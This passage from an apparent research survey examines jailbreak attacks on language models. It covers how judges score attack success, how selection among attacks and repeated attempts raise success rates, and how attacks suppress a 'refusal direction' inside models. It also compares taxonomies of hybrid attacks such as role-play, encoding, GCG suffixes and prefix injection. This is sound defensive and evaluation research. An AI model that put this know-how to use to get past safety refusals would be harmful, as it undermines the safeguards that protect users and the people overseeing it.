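When the researchers read 50 of one model's replies, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts such replies as successes because they contain no refusal, so adding translation to almost any attack could raise its score without producing more harmful answers. In an ablation scored this way, translation would appear to make the attack more effective.

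Which judge is stricter can depend on the attack. A third judge, a trained classifier, gave the translation attack a success rate of 62.7%, between the other two judges' figures. But it scored DeepInception, an attack based on nested fictional scenes, at 0%, while the stricter of the other two scored it at 37.3%. Comparing attacks under a single judge can therefore still be unfair to one tactic.

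*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels on two sets of responses. The best judge, JADES, breaks each harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the response answers them. It agreed with the labels on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other. Methods that ask a language model for one overall verdict generally did worse.

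A judge's overall success rate can look accurate even when many of its individual verdicts are wrong. In the second set, humans labelled 73 of 330 responses as successful, or 22%. A calculation from Mu's figures gives 85 successes, or 26%, for the JailbreakBench judge. About 30 of those were false, but the judge missed about 18 real ones, so most of the errors cancelled out.

Repeated attempts make false positives more serious. JADES wrongly accepted only 3.9% of the failures in the second set, but if its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of ten failed attempts at a request is about 33%. The set excluded plain refusals, which are easier to recognise, so the chance would be lower for a model that mostly refuses. It would rise if a hybrid attack replaced those refusals with vague or garbled answers.

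### Attempts and settings

Nguyen and colleagues also show that the number of attempts can reverse how two attacks rank. On the Vicuna model, DeepInception got one response per request and succeeded on 32% of requests under the stricter judge. An attack that repeatedly rewrote the request could draw up to 25 responses and succeeded on 64%. With a limit of five responses each, DeepInception rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%.

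The change also reduced the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not fully explain its decline. DeepInception's improvement is easier to interpret. If every request had the same 32% chance of success on each try, five tries would succeed about 85% of the time. The measured rate was 66%, which suggests that some requests were much harder than others.

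Repeating a plain request can draw many harmful answers without any jailbreak. Llama 2 answered none of the 50 plain requests when asked once. When asked each one 100 times at ordinary settings, it gave a harmful answer to half of them according to the stricter judge, and to about 42% according to an informal manual check. None of the eight attacks scored above 30% on that model under the same judge, though they had far fewer attempts. A hybrid that includes a long search should therefore be compared with a plain request given the same number of tries, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend.

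Settings can also distort a comparison. Most attacks have adjustable parts, such as the template, the length of the search or the strength of a cipher. A researcher who tries many settings for a new hybrid and compares the best result with its components' results at default settings will overstate what combining adds. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two measures to report alongside the usual success rate.

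The Variant Sensitivity Measure is the gap between the best setting's success rate and the average across all settings, divided by the best rate. It is 0 if every setting works equally well and approaches 1 if only one works. Union Coverage is the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeds.

Suppose a tester tries an attack on ten requests with three settings. The first succeeds on requests 1 to 6, the second on requests 5 to 8, and the third on requests 1 and 2. Their success rates are 60%, 40% and 20%, and the average is 40%, so Variant Sensitivity is (60 − 40) / 60, or 0.33. Together they succeed on requests 1 to 8, so Union Coverage is 80%. The third setting adds nothing to coverage because the first already succeeds on both of its requests.

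Maple and colleagues tested two published attacks on small open models. They ran PAIR, the prompt-refining attack, on Mistral 7B with three templates and up to three rounds of refinement. The best combination of template and rounds succeeded on 69% of 100 requests, the average was 39.7%, and the Union Coverage was 88%. They conclude that the templates are complementary. But trying three templates also gives the attacker three chances. With the maximum number of rounds, the templates succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of requests, and three independent attacks with those rates would be expected to cover 93%. The templates' successes overlapped slightly more than those of independent attacks would, so the higher coverage need not mean that each template suited a different kind of request. Running the best template three times would have been a useful control.

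Their second attack, bijection learning, teaches the model an invented code through examples and then sends the request in that code. Across 36 settings on Mistral 7B, the average success rate was 15.9%, while the best setting reached 81%, about five times the average (a Variant Sensitivity of 0.80). Each request succeeded under at least one setting.

The best setting also left all 26 letters unchanged, so the request was not disguised and the 81% success rate shouldn't be credited to the cipher. The same was true of the best setting on the other two models. When the code changed every letter, the highest success rate was 17% on Mistral and zero on the other two models. The models were probably too weak to learn the code, as GPT-3.5 Turbo had been with Base64.

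### Choosing an attack instead of combining several

Some of a system's success may come from selecting attacks well rather than combining them. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of selection with 70 existing jailbreaks and 15 open-weight models. They trained bandit algorithms on about 9,000 requests to choose which jailbreaks to use, then tested the algorithms on 1,239 other requests.

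Without a jailbreak, the models answered 44% of the test requests on average, so many of the requests didn't need one. The best single jailbreak, a published prompt called libertas, raised the average to 73%. Thompson sampling, one of the bandit methods, reached about 85%, a gain of about 12 points over libertas, with one attempt per request and no new combinations. It reached this level even when it had learned only from requests in other subject areas.

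Choosing mattered far more on some models. Libertas succeeded on only 6% of requests to gpt-oss-20b, while Thompson sampling reached 49% by finding less obvious jailbreaks that worked on that model. Most of the 70 jailbreaks were probably never good choices for it. Across all the models, picking at random from the ten weakest jailbreaks succeeded about 20% of the time, less than half as often as plain requests.

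Letting the system try five different jailbreaks per request raised the average to as much as 97%. The researchers set the models to always give the same answer to the same prompt, so repeating one jailbreak would not have helped. The improvement came from differences between the jailbreaks, which makes the 97% a kind of Union Coverage.

The study shows that selection and extra attempts alone can raise a system's success rate from 73% to 97%. Several of the combined attacks described earlier have reported improvements of that size or smaller. The study doesn't show that combining is useless, because some of the 70 jailbreaks, such as AIM, are themselves hybrids. *RedEvoAgent* argues that attackers need to combine tools because no single tool works on every target, but its evidence is equally consistent with choosing a different tool for each target.

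In RedDarwin, Ma and colleagues compared each combined attack with the parent that had the higher average success over four development models. An attacker who knows the target model can use whichever parent works better on it. On the new requests, the combination of the revised h4rm3l and Cognitive Overload attacks matched the better parent for each model on four of the seven models and did worse on the other three. On the four models where it tied, the better parent already succeeded at least 94% of the time, which left little room for improvement.

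The other two combinations had their largest leads on GPT-5.6 Luna, where they succeeded on 90% and 100% of the new requests. The revised h4rm3l, their stronger parent on average, succeeded on 30%. The gains may come from combining, but the parent that was weaker on average could have been the stronger one on Luna. Checking this would require both parents' results on that model.

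## Do different attacks have the same effect inside the model?

An attack success rate measures only how often an attack works, so it can't show whether two attacks work in the same way. A role-play and an unreadable suffix might both succeed by weakening the same signal inside the model, even if they have no words in common. Researchers can look for such a signal in open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters.

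### The refusal direction

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand, which it updates at every layer. These numbers, called activations, define a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction in that space is a particular pattern of change across all the numbers. Some directions correspond to recognisable concepts, such as a text's topic or language.

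In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a direction for refusal in a model's activations. They gave the model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged its activations at the end of the prompt for each set. They then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one to get a vector, *r*. They repeated this for every layer and several token positions, and kept the vector that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions.

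To erase the direction from an activation *x*, they replaced *x* with *x* − (*x* · *r̂*)*r̂*, where *r̂* is *r* scaled to length one. The product *x* · *r̂* is the amount of *x* that lies along the direction, so the formula sets that amount to zero and leaves the rest of *x* unchanged. They could also strengthen the signal by adding *r* to the activations at one layer.

They tested 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Erasing the direction made the models answer many harmful requests they had refused, while adding *r* made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

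Erasing the direction did not always lead to a high ASR. A permanent version of the edit had an ASR of 79.9% on Llama 2 7B without a system prompt, but only 22.6% with the model's standard one. On Qwen 7B, the system prompt made little difference.

### Attacks that weaken the same signal

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tested four open models for a common effect among 25 types of jailbreak, most of them from Wei and colleagues' 2023 paper. For each type that worked well on a model, they compared the activations for the same requests with and without the jailbreak, in a middle layer at the last token of the instruction. They then averaged the differences into a "jailbreak vector".

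The differences clustered by type of jailbreak. Even GCG attacks formed a cluster, although each request had its own unreadable suffix. The vectors for different types also pointed partly the same way, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 (1 means identical directions and 0 means right angles). Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a similarity close to 0. But at 0.5, only a quarter of one vector's squared length (0.5²) lies along the other, so the vectors also differ a great deal.

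To test whether the common part mattered, Ball and colleagues took jailbreaks that had succeeded and subtracted one type's vector from the activations while the model ran. Whichever vector they used, the average success rate fell from 100% to below 14% on every model. Subtracting a random vector of the same size left it between 57% and 71%. When they added a jailbreak vector instead, plain harmful requests succeeded 27% to 93% of the time, compared with 0% to 19% for a random vector.

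Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, compared the activation shifts caused by attacks with the refusal direction. They ran GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN (a genetic algorithm) and a set of human-written templates against Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. Successful attacks shifted the activations away from refusal much more than expected by chance.

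They then reran the successful attacks while holding the refusal signal at the average level it had for the same harmful requests without an attack. Success rates fell sharply for all four attacks. This is good evidence that these attacks depend on lowering the signal, because restoring it should have made little difference to an attack that worked without lowering it.

Yu and colleagues based a defence, ReFAT, on this finding. It trains a model to refuse harmful requests while the refusal direction is removed from its activations. The table averages the success rates across the three models. Ordinary refusal training used the same data without removing the direction. Continuous adversarial training instead alters the model's representation of the input in whatever way makes a harmful answer most likely.

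| Attack | No extra training | Ordinary refusal training | Continuous adversarial training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 50.7% | 46.8% | 15.5% | 13.8% |
| PAIR | 46.0% | 34.0% | 25.5% | 14.0% |
| AutoDAN | 30.8% | 21.1% | 14.1% | 12.0% |
| Human-written templates | 35.4% | 10.8% | 9.1% | 7.3% |

ReFAT had the lowest average against every attack, as expected if all four depend on the same signal. However, continuous adversarial training achieved most of the same improvement without targeting the refusal direction, so the training results are weaker evidence than the restoration test. ReFAT also failed against some GCG suffixes that made Llama 3 answer in Italian or slang. Yu and colleagues calculated the refusal direction from instructions with little linguistic variety, and suggest using a more diverse set.

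### One signal or several?

Two attacks can weaken the same refusal signal for different reasons. A role-play might lead the model to treat a request as fiction, while an encoding might hide what the request is about. The attacks would then have different effects in the early layers but a similar effect in the later layers that determine whether the model refuses.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of requests too vague to answer and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. Yet adding any of the directions made the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly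 affected how the model refused, for example whether it cited a policy or asked for missing information.

This weakens the inference from Ball and colleagues' blocking experiment. If a push along any of several directions can make a model refuse, one jailbreak's vector may block another even though the two work differently. The restoration test is less open to this objection because it returned the refusal signal only to its usual level for a harmful request.

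Erasing directions revealed differences that had not appeared when they were added. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, the models mostly stopped refusing for safety reasons but still refused about 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. The researchers also used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, and found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal, plus others specific to a topic or style.

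*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two 2025 papers on refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a signal for harmfulness, which appears at the user's instruction, from a signal for refusal, which appears just after it. A jailbreak could therefore suppress refusal while the model's activations still represent the request as harmful.

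That distinction may help settle whether jailbreaks work by making a request look harmless. Ball and colleagues found that most successful jailbreaks lowered a harmfulness signal, but the size of the drop did not track the success rate. On Qwen 14B, one role-play lowered the signal relatively little but still succeeded on 97% of requests. They mainly measured the signal at the marker that ends the instruction. Arditi and colleagues had linked that position to refusal, so the drop may partly reflect weaker refusal. When Ball and colleagues averaged over the whole prompt instead, the drops were smaller on three of the four models.

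*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports that the representations of successful jailbreaks move towards those of the harmful requests through the layers, and lie among them by layer 15. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from plots of three layers, but it is consistent with the model representing the requests as harmful and still answering them.

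### Predicting success on unfamiliar attacks

If all jailbreaks worked the same way, a detector trained on some of them should recognise the rest. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested this with probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations at the end of a prompt and predict whether the attack will succeed. The team applied 35 attacks to 300 harmful requests on five open models. When the training data included every attack, the probes were right at least 70% of the time on all five models and over 80% on three, compared with 50% for guessing.

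The researchers then took the ten most successful attacks, trained probes on nine and tested them on the tenth. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The probes did consistently better on only one model, a Mistral model without explicit safety fine-tuning. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the model's activations.

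The probes could also have failed simply because success rates varied so much between attacks. On the Mistral model, the AIM role-play succeeded over 90% of the time, while the median attack succeeded 26% of the time. A probe could therefore score well on familiar attacks by identifying which attack was used, which would not help with a new one. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that universal features may exist that their probes could not detect.

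Their results are also compatible with a partly shared refusal signal. Yu and colleagues averaged over successful attacks, which emphasizes what the attacks have in common. A probe has to predict the result of each attempt, which may depend on details that differ between attacks.

### Why attacks carry over between models

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) investigated why jailbreaks often transfer between models. They tested 33 attacks, each on 313 requests, against 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and sampled ten responses to each prompt.

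The similarity score for two models compares their activations on the same 10,000 harmless prompts. Each prompt is linked to the 100 others with the closest activations in each model, and the score is the Jaccard index of the two models' sets of links. An attack's strength on one model better predicted its success on another when the two models were similar. Some dissimilar pairs also had strong transfer, but no highly similar pair had weak transfer.

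To test whether similarity between models helps attacks transfer, Angell and colleagues made models more alike. They trained a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" from another family, using only the teacher's answers to harmless instructions. They also included the student's own refusals of harmful requests to preserve its safety training. Similarity rose in all three pairs of models, in one case from 0.28 to 0.42. Attacks that were strong on the student then succeeded more often on the teacher. New GCG attacks built on the trained student also transferred better than those built on the original student.

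The experiment supports a causal link, but the result for existing attacks has another possible explanation. The teacher never changed, so training the student could only change which attacks counted as strong. If training made the student harder to jailbreak, the attacks that still worked on it might work better against any model. Testing the same attacks on an unrelated third model would help distinguish these explanations.

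Angell and colleagues measured similarity between models, so their results suggest that one attack can exploit the same weakness in two similar models, but do not show that two attacks exploit the same weakness in one model. A later version of the study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, reports that personas transferred far more often than ciphers. It suggests that attacks in natural language exploit representations common to many models, while ciphers depend on the quirks of a particular one. Some of the smaller models may also have been unable to read the ciphers.

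### How JailExpert groups attacks

JailExpert, an attack system described in *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2025), uses a similar idea to organise records of earlier jailbreaks. Ball and colleagues' finding that activation differences cluster by type of attack inspired this approach. But commercial models don't expose their activations, so JailExpert uses a separate text-embedding model, which converts a text into a vector that represents its meaning. The system groups attempts by the difference Φ(*J*) − Φ(*I*), where Φ(*J*) is the vector for the full jailbreak and Φ(*I*) is the vector for the original request.

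Each entry in a group contains the request, the full jailbreak, the template and rewriting method used to create it, and a count of its successes and failures. The entries come from four existing attacks, including ReNeLLM and GPTFUZZER. Each group also has a central vector and a representative pattern, a pairing of template and rewriting method that appears often and has worked well.

Given a new request, JailExpert applies every group's representative pattern and calculates how each changes the request's vector. It first tries the pattern whose change is closest to the centre of its group. If that fails, it tries an entry from the same group that has worked well on similar requests, then moves on to the next group.

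JailExpert succeeded on an average of 90% of requests across seven models, compared with 73% for AutoDAN-Turbo, the next-best attack. This does not show that its groups correspond to effects inside the target, because the embedding model has no access to the target's activations. A long template probably accounts for much of the difference between the two vectors, so a role-play and a suffix could fall into separate groups even if both weakened the same refusal signal. The stored records also seem to matter more than the grouping. Removing them caused the largest drop in success, while the benefit of choosing representative patterns shrank as the system was allowed more queries.

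### Is a hybrid's effect the sum of its parts' effects?

Suppose a role-play shifts a model's activations by a vector *a*, and an encoding shifts them by *b*. If the effects add up, a hybrid will shift them by *a* + *b*, but its success rate need not be the sum of the two attacks' success rates.

In an invented example, a model refuses whenever its refusal signal is above 5, and a plain harmful request produces a signal of 10. Role-play and encoding each lower the signal by 3. With either one alone, the signal is 7 and the model refuses, but with both it is 4 and the model complies. A tester would see a large interaction in the success rates, even though the effects inside the model simply add. This may be why some hybrids succeed on requests where each of their parts fails alone, as EquaCode's did on GPT-4o mini.

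The combined internal effect could also differ from the sum of the separate effects. If both tactics act on the same step, the second may add little suppression beyond the first. A persona might change how the model reads the encoded text, giving the hybrid an effect that neither part has alone.

A direct test would run the plain request, each tactic alone and the hybrid on the same open model, then compare the hybrid's shift with *a* + *b* at the same layer and token position. It should measure the shift along the refusal direction separately, because much of the total shift may reflect only the prompt's length or format. Ball and colleagues measured each type of jailbreak by itself and left out attacks that use Base64, including the combinations that did best in Wei and colleagues' tests, so their experiments do not answer the question. Yu and colleagues also measured complete attacks rather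 than their parts.

### Similar effects without common parts

Attacks with a similar internal effect need not share a component or an origin. A GCG suffix and a handwritten role-play can both weaken refusal, even though a search procedure produced the suffix and the role-play's writer may never have heard of GCG. Conversely, if two attackers reword the same persona, only one version might still lower the refusal signal. Similar activations are therefore evidence of a common weakness in the model, but not that one attacker borrowed from another.

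The effect also depends on the model, so two attacks might look alike inside one model and different inside another. Ball and colleagues found that related tactics, such as different restrictions on style, clustered together in the two Vicuna models but less clearly in Qwen and MPT.

Most of this evidence comes from open-weight models, many of them small and released in 2023 or 2024. One exception, which Angell and colleagues cite, is a study by Ameisen and colleagues of how one jailbreak of Claude works. Newer models may refuse in other ways, and researchers can't learn about the filters around the main model from its activations.

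## Can hybrid attacks be sorted into families?

A family is a group of attacks that meet a stated criterion. Anyone can pick a criterion and sort attacks by it, but it is harder to determine whether an attack's family predicts anything else about it. Hybrids are difficult even to sort, because one attack can meet the criteria for several families at once.

### Ten patterns in 78 prompts

Researchers had no established taxonomy of jailbreaks when Liu, Deng and colleagues built one in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023). They found ten patterns in 78 prompts from a website where people shared ChatGPT jailbreaks, and grouped the patterns into three types. Pretending prompts, such as role-play, change the setting but still ask the question. Attention-shifting prompts turn the question into a different task, such as translating or continuing a text. Privilege-escalation prompts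 claim that the model is running in a mode without restrictions.

The types overlapped from the start. Pretending appeared in 76 of the 78 prompts, privilege escalation in 14 and attention shifting in 5, for a total of 95 labels. The ten patterns overlapped more, with an average of two per prompt. That average comes from dividing the published numbers of attempts by the 25 runs each prompt had per topic, which gives 156 pattern labels. Character role-play appeared in 70 prompts, and "assumed responsibility", which encourages the model to rely on its own judgement instead of its rules, appeared in 62. At least 54 prompts therefore used both.

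This makes the success rates for individual patterns hard to interpret. The rates for role-play (87.4%) and assumed responsibility (88.1%) come mostly from the same prompts. The highest rate, 93.5%, comes from only two prompts, which simulate a jailbreak. Liu and colleagues suggest that privilege-escalation patterns did well partly because attackers often combined them with pretending. But 97% of all the prompts used pretending, so it cannot explain why privilege-escalation patterns did better. The rates also cover eight topics, two of which ChatGPT did not restrict at all.

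Three of the researchers labelled the prompts independently, discussed their differences, revised the categories and labelled the prompts again until they agreed. This is a sensible way to build a taxonomy, but it doesn't show how often people would agree on the labels without discussing them.

### Tactic, weakness or construction

Later schemes classify attacks by at least three criteria. Some use the visible tactic, which can be identified from the attack's text alone. Others use the weakness the attack exploits, which requires a theory of why the attack works. Peláez-González and colleagues take this approach, and they need a "mixed" class for attacks that exploit more than one weakness. Still others classify by how the attack was made, for example by separating handwritten prompts from optimised ones, a difference that may not show in the finished text.

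Some schemes mix these criteria. *Guarding the Guardrails* defines its seven families by the main mechanism through which a prompt gets past safeguards:

- Impersonation covers role-play, fiction and harmless-looking settings such as academic research.
- Privilege escalation claims special access or an unrestricted mode.
- Persuasion uses argument, authority, emotion, urgency or threats.
- Cognitive overload distracts the model with complex tasks or very long prompts.
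- Obfuscation disguises the wording of the request.
- Goal conflict gives the model instructions that compete with safety, such as a required opening phrase or a ban on refusing.
- Data poisoning fills the conversation with false premises, bad examples or gradually escalating requests. Despite the name, it doesn't involve the training data.

The paper links goal conflict to what Wei and colleagues call competing objectives, and obfuscation to what they call mismatched generalisation. Impersonation and persuasion are closer to descriptions of tactics, so the AIM prompt, which combines role-play with a required opening, falls into two families even though both of its tactics exploit competing objectives.

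### Seven families in 1,364 dialogues

*Guarding the Guardrails* collected examples through a red-teaming challenge with 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome. Each student had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. The nine tasks included eliciting biased or dangerous content, causing hallucinations and getting the model to reveal a hidden word. The students produced 1,364 dialogues, mostly in Italian, of which 185 (13.6%) succeeded.

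The researchers labelled the dialogues by hand and gave most of them several labels, so the shares of the seven families in the table add up to 168%.

| Label | Share of dialogues | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | 51.0% | 15.1% |
| Goal conflict | 45.7% | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload | 21.2% | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | 18.3% | 14.4% |
| Data poisoning | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| Obfuscation | 10.2% | 9.4% |
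| Privilege escalation | 7.3% | 11.0% |
| Automatic attacks (outside the seven families) | 3.7% | 23.5% |
| No technique | 8.1% | 6.4% |

These rates describe dialogues that include a family, and most of those dialogues also include something else. The students also chose which techniques to use on which tasks, and the tasks differed greatly in difficulty. One task, getting the model to break an arbitrary rule, had a 48% success rate, so a family often used on it would look stronger than it was. Even without these problems, the 7.8-point gap between data poisoning and obfuscation is only about twice its standard error, which is weak evidence of a difference when the two are the highest and lowest of seven families.

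The families' ranking by success rate also depends on how the researchers classified optimised strings. Their taxonomy lists these strings under obfuscation, but they labelled attacks that relied mainly on them "automatic" and kept those attacks outside the seven families. Assuming none of the 51 automatic attacks was already labelled obfuscation, counting them as obfuscation would have made that family's success rate 13.2% and moved it from last place to fourth.

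The paper reports that the most effective pair was prefix injection, which requires the model's reply to open in a particular way, and objective juxtaposition, which pairs a legitimate goal with a harmful one. Together they succeeded in 6 of 20 dialogues (30%). But prefix injection succeeded in 31% of all the combined attacks that included it, so adding objective juxtaposition made no visible difference. The DAN prompts, a well-known group that combines fiction with goal conflict, did about as well, succeeding in 7 of 22 dialogues (32%).

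### Does the taxonomy help a detector?

If a taxonomy describes real features of attacks, it might help a detector recognise them. *Guarding the Guardrails* tested this by having GPT-5 read the user's messages from 91 successful jailbreaks and either name a jailbreak technique or answer that the dialogue was benign. GPT-5 recognised 60 as jailbreak attempts (65.9%) without the taxonomy and 71 (78.0%) with it. With the taxonomy, it caught 13 attempts it had otherwise missed and missed 2 it had otherwise caught, a difference that would rarely arise by chance.

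However, all 91 dialogues were jailbreaks, so a detector that called everything a jailbreak would have scored 100%. A longer prompt describing dozens of ways to attack a model might simply make GPT-5 more suspicious. Including harmless dialogues would have revealed any rise in false alarms. Comparing the taxonomy with an unsorted list of the same techniques would also help, because the gain may have come from the descriptions rather than the division into families.

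In a second test, GPT-5 had to identify the techniques in each dialogue. With the full taxonomy, its average recall, the share of the human labels that it found, rose from 0.22 to 0.26 for families and from 0.14 to 0.20 for the techniques one level below. It still missed about three-quarters of the families, so either it is poor at this task or many of the labels are hard to recover from the text.

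### Two axes instead of one

An attack that combines a persona with an automated search is hard to place in a single list of families, because it fits one family by its persona and another by its search. Fang and colleagues therefore give each of the 30 attacks in Jailbreak Foundry two labels, one for how it searches for candidates and one for how it packages the request.

The search label has four values. A single-pass attack builds one prompt without searching. A sampling attack generates random variants and keeps one that works. A stateful attack changes its approach between attempts based on its own records or a fixed sequence, without using the target's replies. A feedback attack, which Fang and colleagues call "victim-in-the-loop", repeatedly queries the target and uses the replies to improve the prompt.

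Packaging has five values. Reframing changes the wording, for example by putting the request in the past tense. A contextual wrapper is a story, role or report around the request. A formal wrapper turns the request into code, an equation or a structured document. Obfuscation hides the request so that the model has to reconstruct it. Multi-strategy covers attacks whose main idea is to choose or combine kinds of disguise.

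| Search | Reframing | Contextual | Formal | Obfuscation | Multi-strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass | 2 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Sampling | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Stateful | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Feedback | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An attack's search method and its wrapper are independent labels by definition, but they are correlated in this collection. Five of the six feedback attacks use a contextual wrapper, and all three formal wrappers are single-pass. Feedback attacks had the highest average success rate of any search method, 60.3% across ten models, and contextual wrappers averaged almost the same, 60.1%. Because the two groups overlap, it is hard to know how much of either result is due to the search method and how much to the wrapper.

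Only two attacks are in the multi-strategy class. JailExpert reuses records of earlier jailbreaks, and MAJIC chooses a sequence of disguises as it goes. Many of the other 28 attacks are also hybrids. ReNeLLM combines rewriting with a scenario but is labeled "contextual", and FlipAttack can add role-play to its scrambled text but is labeled "obfuscation". EquaCode's title describes it as a multi-strategy attack, but it is classed as a formal wrapper, which is reasonable because equations and code are both formal formats.

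The second axis therefore properly classifies hybrids of a tactic and a search procedure, but hybrids of two tactics still have to go under one of their tactics or into the multi-strategy class, which doesn't identify either. Two prompts in that class might have no tactic in common.

### One category per attack

MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, took the opposite approach to labelling from *Guarding the Guardrails*. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* that overlapping categories weaken agreement between annotators and make results from different organisations hard to compare. Their taxonomy therefore gives every prompt, even a composite one, a single category. MLCommons (2026) says this rule makes labelling deterministic, so that auditors can check what a benchmark covers.

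The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 applies this taxonomy to eight open-weight models. Maple and colleagues report that 11.08% of responses to plain requests were unsafe, compared with 18.65% under attack. The average unsafe rate was 35.7% for role-play and templates and 32.8% for wrappers and schemas, which put the request in a structured format. It was between 12.0% and 14.9% for encoding, direct instructions to override the rules, and two kinds of small changes to the text. The researchers left out a further category, content framing and deception, because of a problem with the evaluator.

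These averages may reflect particular attacks more than categories. The results cover 11 attacks in seven categories, so at least three categories contain only one attack. When an attack produced an invalid prompt, the researchers replaced it with one from another attack in the same category. This keeps the benchmark balanced, but it treats attacks in a category as interchangeable, which a test of the categories would need to establish.

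The automated evaluator is another source of uncertainty, because it wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe responses in a human-labelled set as unsafe. That is higher than the measured unsafe rate for any category, so the evaluator must have had a lower error rate on safe responses across the whole benchmark, probably because plain refusals are easy to judge. A category that draws fewer plain refusals could therefore score higher without producing more harmful answers.

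### Three attacks that do not divide into two families

Suppose that attack A uses role-play and encoding, attack B uses role-play and an optimised suffix, and attack C uses encoding and an optimised suffix. Any two of these attacks share one component and use three between them, so every pair has a Jaccard similarity of 1/3.

Any division into two families puts two of the attacks together and leaves the third alone. Pairing A with B makes a role-play family, pairing A with C makes an encoding family, and pairing B with C makes a suffix family. All three pairs are equally similar, so similarity gives no reason to prefer one division. A clustering program would have to break the tie arbitrarily, perhaps by input order.

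An analyst can break the tie by deciding that role-play matters most. If role-play has a weight of 2 and each of the other components has a weight of 1, A and B share a weight of 2 out of a total of 4, so their similarity is 1/2. Each of the other two pairs shares only 1 out of 4, so its similarity is 1/4. A and B now form a family, but only because of the weight the analyst chose. Doubling the weight of encoding instead would group A with C.

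The weights could come from measured effects, but then the families would depend on the target model. For example, role-play would rank first on GPT-4 and encoding first on Claude v1.3, based on Wei and colleagues' 2023 results for the AIM prompt and Base64.

Existing schemes classify the same three attacks differently.

| Scheme | A: role-play and encoding | B: role-play and suffix | C: encoding and suffix |
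|---|---|---|---|
| Several tactics (*Guarding the Guardrails*) | Impersonation and obfuscation | Impersonation and obfuscation | Obfuscation |
| Exploited weakness (Peláez-González and colleagues) | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| Search method (Fang and colleagues) | Single-pass | Depends on how the attacker found the suffix | Depends on how the attacker found the suffix |
| One dominant mechanism (Maple and colleagues) | Role-play or encoding | Role-play or suffix | Encoding or suffix |

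*Guarding the Guardrails* gives A and B the same family labels because it lists optimised strings under obfuscation. If the annotators decided that B and C relied mainly on the suffix, both would become automatic attacks and A would stand alone. Peláez-González and colleagues' scheme groups all three together because each exploits two of the three weaknesses. The search label would separate B and C from A if the attacker used an automated search to find the suffix, but an attacker who copied a published suffix could produce all three in a single pass.

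### Labels, vectors and overlapping clusters

Giving each attack several labels would preserve information that a single category discards. An analyst could retrieve every attack that uses encoding, including those that also use role-play. This approach would suit a database of attacks or an incident report. However, the groups used to compare families would overlap, because one attack could belong to several families. Seven families also allow 127 possible sets of labels. Even if the 1,254 dialogues in the Rome challenge that used some technique were spread evenly across these sets, each set would have about ten, too few for reliable success rates.

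Complete agreement is also harder to reach with several labels. If two annotators agree on each of seven labels 95% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on the whole set only about 70% of the time (0.95^7). A single label avoids this problem, but two annotators who both see role-play and encoding in attack A may now disagree about which is dominant. If each chose at random, they would agree half the time. A fixed rule that role-play always comes first would restore agreement, but the ranking would still be arbitrary.

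Researchers can record each attack as a vector, with a 1 for each component it uses and a 0 for each it doesn't. If the columns are role-play, encoding and suffix, A is (1, 1, 0), B is (1, 0, 1) and C is (0, 1, 1). Researchers can use these vectors to estimate the effect of each component and each pair without sorting attacks into families. They can also add columns for the search method or the number of messages. But vectors don't provide a short name for each group, which people need when they report results or decide what to test. A simple vector also leaves out the order of the steps, which h4rm3l's notation preserves. To measure the distance between two vectors, researchers still have to decide how much each column counts.

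Overlapping clusters allow an attack to belong to more than one group. In the example, A and B form a role-play cluster, A and C an encoding cluster, and B and C a suffix cluster, so every pair of attacks that shares a component stays together. But each cluster corresponds to one of the three components, so the clusters add no information beyond the component labels.

Clusters would be informative if certain components occurred together more often than their separate frequencies suggest. Two common components will often appear together by chance. Role-play and assumed responsibility appeared together in at least 54 of Liu and colleagues' 78 prompts, but if 70 prompts use one and 62 use the other, about 56 would contain both by chance. The overlap would be good evidence of a cluster only if it were close to the maximum possible, 62.

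### Tests of a family

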